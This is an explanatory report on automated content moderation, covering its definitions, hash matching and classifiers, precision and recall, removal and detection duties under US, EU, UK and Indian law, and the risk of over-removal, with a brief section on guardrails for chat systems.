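# Automated content moderation on online platforms and its reuse as guardrails in chat systems

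## What automated content moderation is and what it covers

Automated content moderation is the use of software to find posts, files, adverts and accounts that break a law or a company's rules, and to act on them. The software either compares new material with known forbidden material or estimates how likely the new material is to break a rule. It then triggers an action, such as removing a post, or recommends one to a human reviewer. Social networks, video sites, marketplaces and comment sections all use it, mainly because their users upload more than any staff could review.

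A video on TikTok can go through most stages of moderation. According to TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation*, software checks each upload before other users can see it, using signals such as the images, audio, title, description and keywords. If the software finds no violation, the video goes live. If it has high confidence in a violation in a clear-cut category such as nudity, it removes the video automatically. It sends less certain cases to a moderator. After a video goes live, viewers may report it, and the system may send it to a moderator for another look if it gathers many views. If TikTok removes a video, it tells the creator why, and a moderator decides any appeal.

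Most of this moderation happens without human review. In *How TikTok balances AI, human moderation to protect users*, Gatchalian (2025) reported that TikTok flagged 1.6 million videos a day and that its systems removed 85 percent of them before they reached a moderator. That is about 1.36 million automatic removals a day, which leaves about 240,000 flagged videos. Automatic removal is fairly recent in the United States and Canada, where, until the summer of 2021, TikTok's software flagged possible violations at upload and a member of the safety team confirmed them before removal (TikTok, 2021).

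The software applies rules that come from law, company policy and commercial goals. "Policy" here means a company's written rules on what it allows and its internal instructions for applying them. YouTube, for example, removes or restricts videos that break its policies or a law, and separately reviews whether videos are suitable for advertising.

### Three definitions

Writers on content moderation define its scope quite differently, which matters to anyone deciding which systems to audit or report on.

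The broadest well-known definition comes from the legal scholar Grimmelmann (2015), whose *The Virtues of Moderation* defines moderation as the "governance mechanisms that structure participation in a community" to help members cooperate and to prevent abuse. Under this definition, a moderator can exclude people, charge them, organise what they post or shape the norms they follow. Organising includes deletion, editing, user ratings and search ranking. Software can do all of these things, though some better than others, and it is worst at setting norms. The definition also covers design choices that change behaviour before anyone has broken a rule, such as a one-time $5 registration fee, which deters many casual troublemakers. But it excludes almost nothing. It counts the monthly subscription to an online game as moderation, and a list of a platform's moderation systems based on it would include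 most of the product.

*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) uses a deliberately narrow definition. It focuses on large commercial platforms and counts only systems that classify what users post, by matching or by prediction, "leading to a decision and governance outcome" such as removal, blocking in one country or taking down an account. It excludes norms, interface design and recommender systems (software that chooses what to show each user). An auditor can list the systems that remain, because each has an input, a method and a decision. However, the definition also leaves out purely human moderation, the volunteer-run forums where much moderation still happens and, taken literally, every measure short of a block.

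The legal definition is in Article 3(t) of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Keller and Barata, *Digital Services Act (DSA)*). It covers activities, "whether automated or not", by which providers of intermediary services detect, identify and address illegal content or information that conflicts with their terms and conditions. Intermediary services transmit, cache or store information for their users. The measures include removal, disabling access, demotion, demonetisation (cutting off the money that a post earns) and suspending accounts. This definition is broader than that of Gorwa and colleagues because it includes human decisions and milder measures, but narrower than Grimmelmann's because the activity must target material that is illegal or against the terms. The material must also come from "recipients of the service", meaning users, including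 business users.

For someone running a system, the most practical definition of automated content moderation is software that matches or classifies content or accounts under a set of rules and triggers or recommends an action. This combines the mechanism from Gorwa and colleagues with the range of actions in the European Union text. The definition includes recommending an action because much moderation software only decides what a human reviewer will look at next. Such software is only part of moderation. *Expanding the debate about content moderation* (Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues, 2020) also includes the rules themselves, the human labour and the institutions that hear appeals. The software needs the rules to have something to enforce, and it needs the people and institutions to correct its errors.

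### Matching or prediction, hard or soft

Automated moderation systems differ mainly in how they identify material and what they do about it. Some use matching to check whether a file is the same as one already on a list. This is usually done through hash matching, which compares a short fingerprint of the file with the fingerprints of known material. Others use prediction, in which a model called a classifier gives new content a category or a score for how likely it is to break a rule. The response can be hard moderation, which removes or blocks content or suspends accounts, or soft moderation, which labels an item, ranks it lower or limits its reach. Gorwa and colleagues combined these two distinctions and gave an example of a system for each of the four combinations.

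| | Matching | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for finding known images of child sexual abuse | Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity |
| **Soft** | Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted audio and video | Quality filter, Twitter's tool for making low-quality or spam-like posts less visible |

The table's rows, which sort systems by the action they lead to, are less clear-cut than its columns. Perspective returns only a score, so the website using it decides whether to delete a comment, queue it for a moderator or warn its writer. Content ID lets a copyright holder either take a video down or collect a share of its advertising revenue, so the same match can lead to a hard action or to none that a viewer would notice. Gorwa and colleagues acknowledge that operators can often set up a system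 to fit either row, and they placed each system by its main emphasis.

The paper's definition excludes soft moderation, but its table has a row for it. "Soft" most likely refers to norms, design and recommender systems in the definition, and to flagging and lower ranking in the table. Flagging an item for a reviewer is better treated as separate from both hard and soft moderation, because it doesn't affect the user until the reviewer acts.

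The rows still matter for oversight, because users notice hard actions much more easily than soft ones. Grimmelmann observed that a person who loses access to a community can generally tell, whereas a search user does not know which pages the search engine hides. People tend to complain about an unjustified removal, but after an unjustified demotion they may see only an unexplained fall in readership.

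The history of the systems in the table starts with spam. Users fighting spam on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, experimented with automatic filters, and in 1993 one of these, called Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation, was released by accident. Lists of banned words followed, along with what Grimmelmann records as the "Scunthorpe problem", in which a filter blocks an innocent word because it contains a forbidden one. Wikipedia's editors later used bots against vandalism. YouTube announced Content ID in 2007, and Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009, according to Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Both systems found only copies and near-copies of listed material. The large-scale turn to prediction came in 2017, the year Jigsaw announced Perspective. That June, Google scientists published a method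 that made machine-learning systems easier to train, days before Google promised new classifiers for violent extremism. By January 2025, Meta was using large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read instructions and write answers, to get a second opinion on some content before acting on it. Jigsaw is now closing Perspective. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has advanced.

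### Borderline cases

Spam filtering is moderation under all three definitions. Grimmelmann uses spam filters as an example of automatic deletion, and Gorwa and colleagues list spam among the problems that platforms police by algorithm. The European Union definition covers spam filtering wherever spam breaks a service's terms. EU law requires platforms to explain each restriction of a user's content in a statement of reasons, but it exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Two platforms' totals for moderation decisions are therefore hard to compare unless one knows whether each total includes spam.

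Advert review covers two separate jobs. In the first, a platform checks the adverts themselves. When it rejects an advert for a forbidden product, it applies its rules to a customer's material. This looks like moderation in the legal sense as well, since business users count as recipients of the service. In the second, a platform decides whether adverts should run beside a creator's video, as YouTube does in its suitability review. The video stays up, but its creator may lose income. The legal definition explicitly includes this practice, called demonetisation, while the narrow definition has no obvious place for it. Even so, Gorwa and colleagues describe YouTube's demonetising classifiers in their survey of moderation systems.

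The definitions differ most on lower ranking. Grimmelmann treats it as similar to deletion but milder, and at the extreme as equivalent, because a search result ranked ten-thousandth is effectively invisible. The European Union text covers demotion when it responds to illegal or rule-breaking material, but treats ordinary ranking by a user's preferences separately, as something a recommender system does. Platforms also demote material that they dislike but do not ban, which falls between these two cases. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK's communications regulator, describes services that demote clickbait, sensational stories and posts that come close to breaking a rule. Whether demoting clickbait is moderation in the EU sense seems to depend on whether the company's terms mention clickbait.

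All three definitions include account suspension. But a platform may suspend an account for how it behaves without having classified any post, and a definition that mentions only content would miss this. Gillespie and colleagues report that WhatsApp, whose encryption prevents the company from reading messages, uses machine learning to detect abusive behaviour and was disabling more than two million accounts a month in 2019.

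WhatsApp also moderates private messaging without reading the messages. It scans profile pictures, which it does not encrypt, and this has helped it find child sexual abuse material. In 2018 it cut the number of times a user could forward a message from twenty to five. WhatsApp says such measures reduced forwarding by 25 percent worldwide, but outside researchers cannot check this because only the company has the data. The forwarding limit counts as moderation under Grimmelmann's definition but not under that of Gorwa and colleagues, because it applies to every message without classifying any.

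Under the European Union text, scanning private messages can legally count as content moderation, even though email and private messaging are not "online platforms", a category with extra duties. They fall outside that category because the sender picks a finite set of readers. But the text lists interpersonal communication among the intermediary services, and its definition of content moderation applies to intermediary services in general. Public groups and open channels inside a messaging app may still trigger the platform duties.

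Blocking a post in only one country is a form of hard moderation. Gorwa and colleagues list it among their moderation outcomes, and in the EU a statement of reasons must give a decision's territorial scope where relevant. Websites also block content by country for reasons unrelated to moderation in the narrow or legal sense. For example, a website may show a film only in countries where it holds a licence, even though the film breaks no rules.

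An age gate for particular videos needs two kinds of software. The first marks a video as adults-only and restricts access to it, which fits the working definition above because it classifies content. The second establishes how old a visitor is. It classifies no content, and only Grimmelmann's notion of exclusion clearly covers it. Ofcom lists age-gating among the measures that services take alongside removal.

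A chatbot's answers fit none of the three definitions well. They fall outside the narrow definition and the legal one because no user wrote them. Grimmelmann's definition requires a community whose members share content with each other, which poorly describes one person typing to a program. The European Union's liability exemptions also do not cover information that comes from the provider itself, which suggests that a company could not easily treat its chatbot's answers as somebody else's speech. Screening what the user types might count as moderation because that content does come from a user, provided that the chat service is an intermediary service.

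Companies nonetheless reused moderation tools for chat systems. Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective, which Jigsaw built for comment sections, to evaluate the toxicity of their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. This work happens before or between conversations, whereas a guardrail runs during them. A guardrail is a check outside the chat model that screens what a user sends (an input check) or what the model answers (an output check). The classifier that makes a guardrail's decisions is called the guardrail model.

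### Before and after publication, with and without a report

Checking material before publication can prevent anyone from seeing it, while a later check can only limit how many people do. In the typical process that Ofcom describes, a service compares each upload with databases of known violating material and publishes whatever does not match, usually within seconds. Classifiers may run before or after publication. Only a few services have people review everything before it appears, because this is expensive and users may resent it.

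The attack on the Al Noor Mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 severely strained checks at upload. The attacker streamed the killings live on Facebook, and copies spread immediately, some with watermarks or other edits. Gorwa and colleagues cite Facebook's figures that, in the first 24 hours, users uploaded versions of the video at least 1.5 million times and the company blocked about 1.2 million of these before they appeared. By then, Facebook had fingerprinted about 800 different versions. It had blocked 80 percent of the uploads of a single known video, but still had some 300,000 copies to deal with after publication.

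Later checks depend on something drawing attention to the post. In proactive detection, the platform's own software searches for violations. Otherwise, a user or an outside organisation has to see the material and report it, which can only happen after publication. Moderators usually see only what has been flagged in one of these ways. TikTok states that it finds the vast majority of the content it removes before anyone has viewed or reported it. This claim covers only removed content, so it excludes violations that no software flagged and no one reported.

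In January 2025, Meta began relying more on user reports. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, quoted by Kayyali, said the company had used filters to scan for any policy violation. It would now focus them on illegal and high-severity material, and wait for a user report before acting on lesser violations. Fewer automatic checks mean fewer mistaken removals, but some users must see the material before the platform acts, and a reported post may stay up until a moderator reaches it.

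### Counting the errors

Every automated moderation system makes two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is permitted content that the system flags, and a false negative is violating content that it misses. In a hypothetical example, users upload 1,000 posts and 50 of them break a rule, so the prevalence of violations (their share of all content) is 5 percent. A classifier gives every post a score between 0 and 1, and the platform acts on any post that scores above a threshold. The table compares two thresholds for the same classifier and posts.

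| Of 1,000 posts | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Violating posts missed (false negatives) | 10 | 20 |
| Permitted posts flagged (false positives) | 20 | 2 |
| Permitted posts left alone | 930 | 948 |
| Precision | 40 of 60 (67%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| Recall | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the rule, and recall is the share of violating items that the system flags. For a given classifier, raising the confidence threshold for flagging usually improves precision but lowers recall. Improving both at once requires a better classifier. Meta accepted this trade-off in January 2025, when Zuckerberg said that its filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down.

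Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the least helpful of the common measures. It is 97 percent at the lower threshold, but a system that flagged nothing would score 95 percent, because 950 of the 1,000 posts are fine. Kayyali warns that a platform that calls a classifier "99% accurate" may mean accuracy, precision or recall.

The phrase "false positive rate" also needs careful reading. Axios' *TikTok introducing more automation to video removals* (2021) reported a false positive rate of 5 percent for automated removals in TikTok's tests. The natural reading is that one removal in twenty was a mistake, which is a precision of 95 percent. In statistics, though, the term normally means the share of permitted items that a system wrongly flags. Under that definition, the system in the example would wrongly flag 5 percent of 950 permitted posts, or about 48. That is more than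 the 40 violating posts that the lower threshold catches, so most removals would be mistakes.

According to leaked Facebook documents from 2020, which Kayyali cites, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time. This figure has the same ambiguity. Presumably it means that 77 percent of the deletions were wrong, a precision of 23 percent, since Facebook can hardly have deleted three quarters of all harmless Arabic posts.

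Precision also depends on how common violations are, which people can overlook when they move a classifier from a test set to a live service. If only 5 posts in 1,000 break the rule, with the same lower threshold and error rates, the classifier catches 4 of them and wrongly flags about 21 permitted posts. Precision drops from 67 percent to 16 percent, although the classifier has not changed. A classifier that performs very well in testing may therefore be unfit to remove posts for rare violations without human review.

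Prevalence can also be measured by views. Ofcom notes that Facebook and Instagram publish a "prevalence" figure and YouTube and Snap a "violative view rate", both of which reflect how much violating content people see. If the 50 violating posts in the example drew only 1 percent of all views because the platform removed most of them early, prevalence would be 5 percent by posts and 1 percent by views. The figure by views is closer to the harm users experience, but it is an average, so it would be the same if a small group of users saw nearly all of those posts.

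## Working out what the law requires of a platform

Few laws order a platform to use moderation software, but most require things that are hard to do at scale without it, such as removing material soon after a complaint or searching for known illegal images. Others require a platform to report crimes, explain its decisions, hear appeals or assess the risks of its service. A separate group of laws limits these duties by protecting platforms from liability for users' posts, restricting how much monitoring a government can demand and, in the United States, treating many of a platform's editorial choices as its own speech. Most of the duties depend on where the users are, so a service with users in several countries has to meet several sets at once.

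### Removing material after a notice or an order

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, is an early and much-copied removal law. It protects a host from damages for its users' infringements if the host names an agent to receive complaints, removes material "expeditiously" after a proper notice, and has a policy for terminating repeat infringers. The user can answer with a counter-notice, and the host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. Removal is a condition of immunity, so a host that ignores a notice commits no separate offence, but the copyright owner can sue it.

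Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies a similar rule to every kind of illegal content. A host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, provided it acts promptly once it does. Article 16 requires hosts to give people an electronic way to send notices. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent provider could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination, so a vague complaint about a disputed statement may not be enough. The host must decide in a timely, diligent and objective way, though the DSA does not set a deadline in hours. If software made the decision, the host must tell the person who complained.

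Fixed deadlines mostly come from laws about particular kinds of material. Under the EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, a host must remove an item or block it throughout the EU within one hour of receiving a removal order. Only a national authority can issue an order. If it has never sent that host one before, it must explain the procedure at least 12 hours ahead, except in an emergency. The regulation does not cover material published for journalism, education, art or research.

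The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the subject or their representative. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The rule does not cover email or broadband providers. A request needs a signature, enough information to locate the image, a good-faith statement that the subject did not consent, and contact details. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

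India's deadlines are much shorter. Its Information Technology Rules of 2021 gave platforms 24 hours to act on a person's complaint about an intimate or impersonating image, and 36 hours to obey a court order or government notice. Amendments in force since 20 February 2026 cut these periods to two and three hours, respectively. The government can issue notices on broad grounds, including public order, decency and defamation. A platform that misses a deadline risks losing its legal immunity for what users post.

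In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires a service to take down illegal content "swiftly" once it knows about it, but again sets no deadline in hours. Ofcom points to newer legislation that requires services to take down intimate images within 48 hours.

### Searching for material

In most of these jurisdictions a platform does not have to look for illegal material and can wait until someone points it out. Copyright in the EU is one exception. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes large content-sharing services directly liable for what users upload unless they make "best efforts" to obtain licences and to keep out specific works for which the rights holders have supplied the necessary information. After a notice, they must also try to stop the same work from being uploaded again. Poland challenged the article, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2022. The court accepted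 that a service with very many uploads can meet this duty only with automatic recognition tools, but it ruled out filters that do not adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones.

India uses softer wording. Services with more than five million registered users there must "endeavour" to use automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and exact copies of material they have already removed.

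The UK goes further than either. The Online Safety Act requires proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the most serious illegal content, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and intimate image abuse. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures for doing this. A provider that follows them counts as complying, and one that chooses other measures has to show that they also meet the duty. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a press release from the UK's culture department, says that pornography sites "must" use hash matching, although the codes are formally only recommendations. In practice the difference may be small, because few providers will want to defend an alternative.

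The codes do not apply hash matching to every service. They select services by risk, size and type.

| Material | Services that should use hash matching | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known child sexual abuse images | Large services at medium or high risk; high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users; high-risk file-sharing services | In force since March 2025 |
| The same images on pornography services | Pornography services where users share content | Before Parliament since 16 November |
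| Intimate image abuse | Large services at medium or high risk; high-risk services that are pornographic, have more than 700,000 monthly UK users or offer file sharing; large general search engines | Drafts submitted in May; Ofcom expected them to take effect in autumn |
| Known terrorist material | File-sharing services of any size, according to one critic; official summaries differ on the rest | Before Parliament since 16 November |

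"Large" means more than seven million monthly UK users. The row on intimate image abuse draws on Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) and *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026). On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put the intimate-image measures in place.

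Under the draft for user-to-user services, a service checks everything already on it within a reasonable time, and checks new uploads before UK users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. Its response to a match depends on whether anyone has confirmed that the original image was abusive. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) sets the database StopNCII.org as the standard to equal or beat. Victims can create fingerprints for it on their own devices without sharing the image. This protects their privacy, but it means that possibly nobody else has looked at the image. The first time an upload matches an unconfirmed fingerprint, the service should therefore treat the match as grounds for suspicion and review the content. For later matches, and for confirmed fingerprints, it may remove the upload automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology.

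The November 2026 measures also cover child sexual abuse images that nobody has previously identified. Ofcom recommends that relevant services use technology to detect them, according to *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, a minister's statement to Parliament (Murray, 2026). This requires prediction, which has a higher risk of error than matching known files. Ofcom also recommends that services ban users who share such material. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom then issues them, so they cannot apply before mid-January 2027. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending detection technology to more kinds of harm.

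The official accounts differ on which services the terrorism measure covers. Murray says only that Ofcom recommends hash matching to "services", while according to the DCMS press release the measure applies to "all other platforms". Baker (2026), of the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, reads it as covering every file-sharing platform, including many small ones. The press release is probably too broad, since each of the other hash-matching measures covers only selected services. A provider needs to check the application clause of the draft code.

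### Reporting crimes, explaining decisions and assessing risks

US law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, as soon as reasonably possible. The same statute states that providers need not monitor users or search for the material. The law leaves searching voluntary for a constitutional reason. If the government required companies to search, courts might treat them as its agents, and defendants could then ask judges to exclude evidence that the companies had found without a warrant.

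Many companies search anyway, and they file many reports. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a total of over 2.6 million from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the last quarter of 2025. Over 2 million concerned shared photos and videos, and over 660,000 inappropriate interactions with children. Because the law requires companies to report only what they know about, a company that searches less has less to report. A fall in reports may therefore mean that companies are scanning less rather than that abuse has declined.

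The EU's general reporting duty, in Article 18 of the DSA, requires hosts to tell the police or courts about any suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but not about other crimes. The UK's Online Safety Act contains a duty to report child sexual exploitation to the National Crime Agency.

The duties to explain and to hear appeals are strongest in the EU. Article 14 of the DSA requires a service to describe its moderation in its terms, including its use of algorithms and human review, and to apply those terms with due regard to users' fundamental rights. Article 17 requires a host that restricts content to send the user a statement of the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. Online platforms also send copies to a public database. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of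 charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and software alone may not make them. The appeal rules exempt most small companies.

Article 15 also requires public reporting. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists what the yearly reports should include, including the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. The largest platforms and search engines report every six months, and the first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026.

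Risk assessment applies to the service as a whole. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess systemic risks at least once a year and to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to free expression, so a platform must also assess the risk that its filter removes too much. An independent auditor checks the work every year. In the UK, every service under the Online Safety Act must assess its risk of illegal content, however small the service is. The result affects which of Ofcom's measures apply, so the assessment is the first document to write, well before choosing a detection tool.

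### Limits on what governments can demand

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives platforms their broadest protection, under which a platform is not legally the publisher or speaker of what its users post. Courts have applied this even when the platform knew about the post, so the victim of a defamatory comment can generally sue the writer but not the site. A second clause protects good-faith decisions to restrict material that the platform considers objectionable. The section does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property or certain sex-trafficking claims, which is why copyright needs its own notice system. It is also uncertain whether the section covers recommendations. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "blackout challenge" video to a ten-year-old was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it.

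The EU's protection is weaker because it ends when the host knows of illegal content and fails to act. This gives hosts a reason not to look for illegal content, since they would then know of less of it. Article 7 of the DSA addresses this by providing that a host does not lose its protection merely because it searches voluntarily and in good faith.

Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor what users store or to look actively for illegal activity. Specific searches are still allowed, though the line between specific and general is hard to draw. In 2019, the Court of Justice held that a national court could order Facebook to remove posts identical to one that had called an Austrian politician a "corrupt oaf", whoever posted them. The order could also cover equivalent posts, as long as Facebook could find them without making its own legal assessment. In December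 2025, in a case about a false advert offering a woman's sexual services, the same court held that data protection law requires an online marketplace to check adverts for sensitive personal data before publishing them. The marketplace cannot use its immunity as a host to avoid this duty. It is unsettled how far the ruling applies beyond marketplaces, but it leaves services less room to wait for complaints.

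Private messages have a separate rule. EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of communications, so from 2021 messaging and webmail services relied on a temporary exemption to scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse. The EU extended the exemption once, to 3 April 2026, and it then lapsed. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, has called for it to be restored. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*, from November 2026, still links to a page headed "EU ePrivacy Derogation Lapse", which suggests that the exemption had not returned by then. Such links can be out of date, so a messaging service should confirm the position before it scans in the EU. The lapse does not affect public posts.

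The UK has no general ban like Article 8. Its codes can recommend detection technology only for content that users share publicly, but Ofcom can also issue a Technology Notice, which orders a particular service to use accredited technology against terrorist or child abuse content. For child abuse content, the order can cover private messages. Ofcom consulted on minimum accuracy standards for this technology, and in its annual report for 2025 it still planned to send its advice to the government in spring 2026.

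In the United States, the First Amendment also limits laws that tell platforms what to keep up. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. But the majority explained that choosing and arranging other people's posts under one's own standards is expressive activity, and that a state may not interfere merely to improve the balance of opinion. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett, agreeing separately, asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a company lets an AI tool decide what is "hateful". A company would presumably have a better claim to protection if its software applied a written policy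 that people had adopted.

### How deadlines and volume lead to automation

A short deadline increases the number of moderators a platform needs at busy times, even when the total number of notices stays the same. If a platform receives 10,000 notices a day and each takes three minutes to review, it needs 500 hours of work a day, or about 21 moderators reviewing at any moment around the clock. With a 48-hour deadline, the platform can let a queue build up in busy periods and clear it later. With a two-hour deadline, if notices arrive at three times the average rate for an evening, it needs about 60 moderators on duty that evening, covering all its languages. Software can handle such a peak at almost no extra cost.

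Deadlines alone do not always force automation. The European Commission counted 349 removal orders under the terrorist content regulation across the whole EU in the year and a half to the end of 2023. Someone on call at night can handle those, and the regulation expressly bars authorities from obliging a host to use automated tools. Volume and duties concerning copies matter as much as speed. A platform that must look for identical copies of an image has little choice but to compare files automatically. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* on the intimate-image measures presents this as an advantage, because hash matching finds identical images without a person reviewing every upload.

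Meta reports that a limited number of countries directly oblige it to restrict content automatically and at scale, and that this explains their comparatively high numbers of restrictions. It separately counts posts that break a country's law but not Meta's own rules, and typically blocks them only in that country. Meta made over 35 million such restrictions on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025 and over 27 million, or nearly 150,000 a day, in the second. It attributes the fall to "a slight reduction in automated geoblocks in Indonesia", meaning blocks that apply in one country only. These geoblocks had peaked in the first half of 2024.

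If a slight reduction in Indonesia accounts for a drop of about eight million, Indonesia must make up a very large part of the worldwide total. That total is therefore a poor measure of how much governments in general demand. It also counts restrictions rather than orders, and does not show how many of the blocked posts were illegal.

### Over-removal and the safeguards against it

The main objection to these laws is that they make platforms remove lawful material. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), a lawyer's review of proposed changes to the UK law, lists "baked-in over-removal" among the critics' complaints. Let *p* be the probability that a post is illegal, *L* the cost to the platform of leaving up an illegal post, and *C* the cost of removing a lawful one. Removal is cheaper on average when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*L* + *C*). If the two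 mistakes cost the same, the platform should remove posts that are more likely illegal than not. If a fine makes *L* 19 times as large as *C*, the platform saves money by removing any post with more than a 5 percent chance of being illegal. The Take It Down Act creates such an imbalance because it penalises late removal but protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith.

France's Constitutional Council accepted an argument of this kind in June 2020. It struck down a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal content after any user's complaint, because the short deadline and the fine for each failure would encourage platforms to remove whatever people reported. It also struck down a one-hour rule for terrorist and child abuse material, partly because officials alone decided what was illegal. The EU adopted its own one-hour rule the following year, with a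 right to challenge orders in court.

Studies show that wrongful removal happens, but they provide less evidence of how much of it the law causes. In a Dutch experiment in 2004, the campaign group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century text, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then sent each a false complaint. Seven took it down. The test was small and is now old. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million copyright requests, most of them automated and sent to Google's search engine. In about 4 percent, the material did not match the work that the sender claimed, and almost 30 percent were of questionable validity. These figures count requests, whether or not the material was removed.

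*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, gives a much higher number. The think tank's legal experts examined comments that had disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, and judged between 87.5 and 99.7 percent of them lawful. Some of the deletions may still have been justified, since platforms and page owners are free to delete spam or abuse that no law forbids. The three studies support the claim that platforms often remove lawful speech. They are only weak evidence that short deadlines are the reason, because none of them separates the effect of a deadline from that of company rules or careless complaints.

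Small services may respond by leaving a country. Baker expects many to respond to the UK's terrorism measure by blocking British users, complying at some expense, or ignoring the fines. Smith cites a government estimate that the Act covers 100,000 providers worldwide, and that 80 percent of the 25,000 in the UK have fewer than ten employees. A service that blocks a country removes all of its lawful content there, and counts of moderation decisions would not include that removal.

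Defenders of the laws point to safeguards such as the EU's statements of reasons and human-supervised appeals, and copyright counter-notices in the United States, which help users to reverse mistakes. Under Ofcom's draft in the UK, providers should balance precision against recall, taking account of the share of false positives, and record in writing how they chose the balance. They should review it at least every six months, have people check an appropriate proportion of matches, and try to remove from the database any fingerprint found to be wrong. Smith adds that users' right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights is at stake when a platform acts on its duties under the Act, so the rules have to be predictable for users as well as companies.

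Checks on a filter's settings can stop mistakes before they affect anyone, but an appeal starts only after the platform has removed the post, which may be too late for news or an election. The Take It Down Act has neither a counter-notice nor a specific penalty for false requests. It does not prevent an operator from notifying the person who posted the image and offering an appeal, as long as the image comes down in time.

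### One image, one clip and one insult

Suppose a large social network with users in all four jurisdictions has to deal with three public posts. The first is an intimate photograph of an adult, which a former partner posted without consent. The second is a clip in which a banned terrorist group celebrates an attack. In the third, a user calls a local politician a corrupt oaf.

| | Intimate image | Terrorist clip | Insult |
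|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Remove within 48 hours of a valid request, and look for known identical copies | Generally no duty to remove; the platform may do so under its own rules | No duty to remove; the platform is not liable either way |
| **European Union** | Decide promptly after a notice; remove if illegal | Remove within one hour of an authority's order; act promptly on other notices | Depends on national law; a court may order removal, including of identical posts |
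| **United Kingdom** | Remove swiftly, with a 48-hour limit under newer legislation; hash matching under Ofcom's code | Remove swiftly; hash matching under the November measures if the service is in scope | Normally no duty, unless it amounts to an offence such as harassment |
| **India** | Act within two hours of the person's complaint | Remove within three hours of a court order or government notice | Answer a complaint, normally within seven days; remove within three hours of an order |

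The simplest course is to remove the image everywhere within two hours of any credible complaint and add its fingerprint to a list. Almost no one has a legitimate interest in keeping it up, and a platform that meets India's deadline also meets the others. In the EU, the platform must still send the former partner a statement of reasons and allow an appeal.

By contrast, the platform should block the insult only where a court or a valid notice requires it, and record the legal ground and the territory. Applying the strictest country's law worldwide would suppress criticism of a politician that is lawful in most places.

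The clip is harder, because the same footage can be propaganda in one post and evidence in another. The EU regulation does not apply if a news channel shows ten seconds of it in a report, but a system that matches video fingerprints may flag the report as well as the group's upload. The platform can automatically remove exact copies of that upload. A person needs to review edited versions and anything from a news organisation, and the platform needs enough staff on call to do this within an hour if an order arrives.

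## Turning company policy and commercial goals into rules

Much of what platforms remove is lawful in at least some of the countries where people can see it. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reported that in the first quarter of 2025 Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam, 5.1 million of bullying or harassment and 3.4 million of hateful conduct. Meta made about 27 million restrictions under local law in the second half of that year. It also bans much of the insult, nudity and hateful speech that US law protects.

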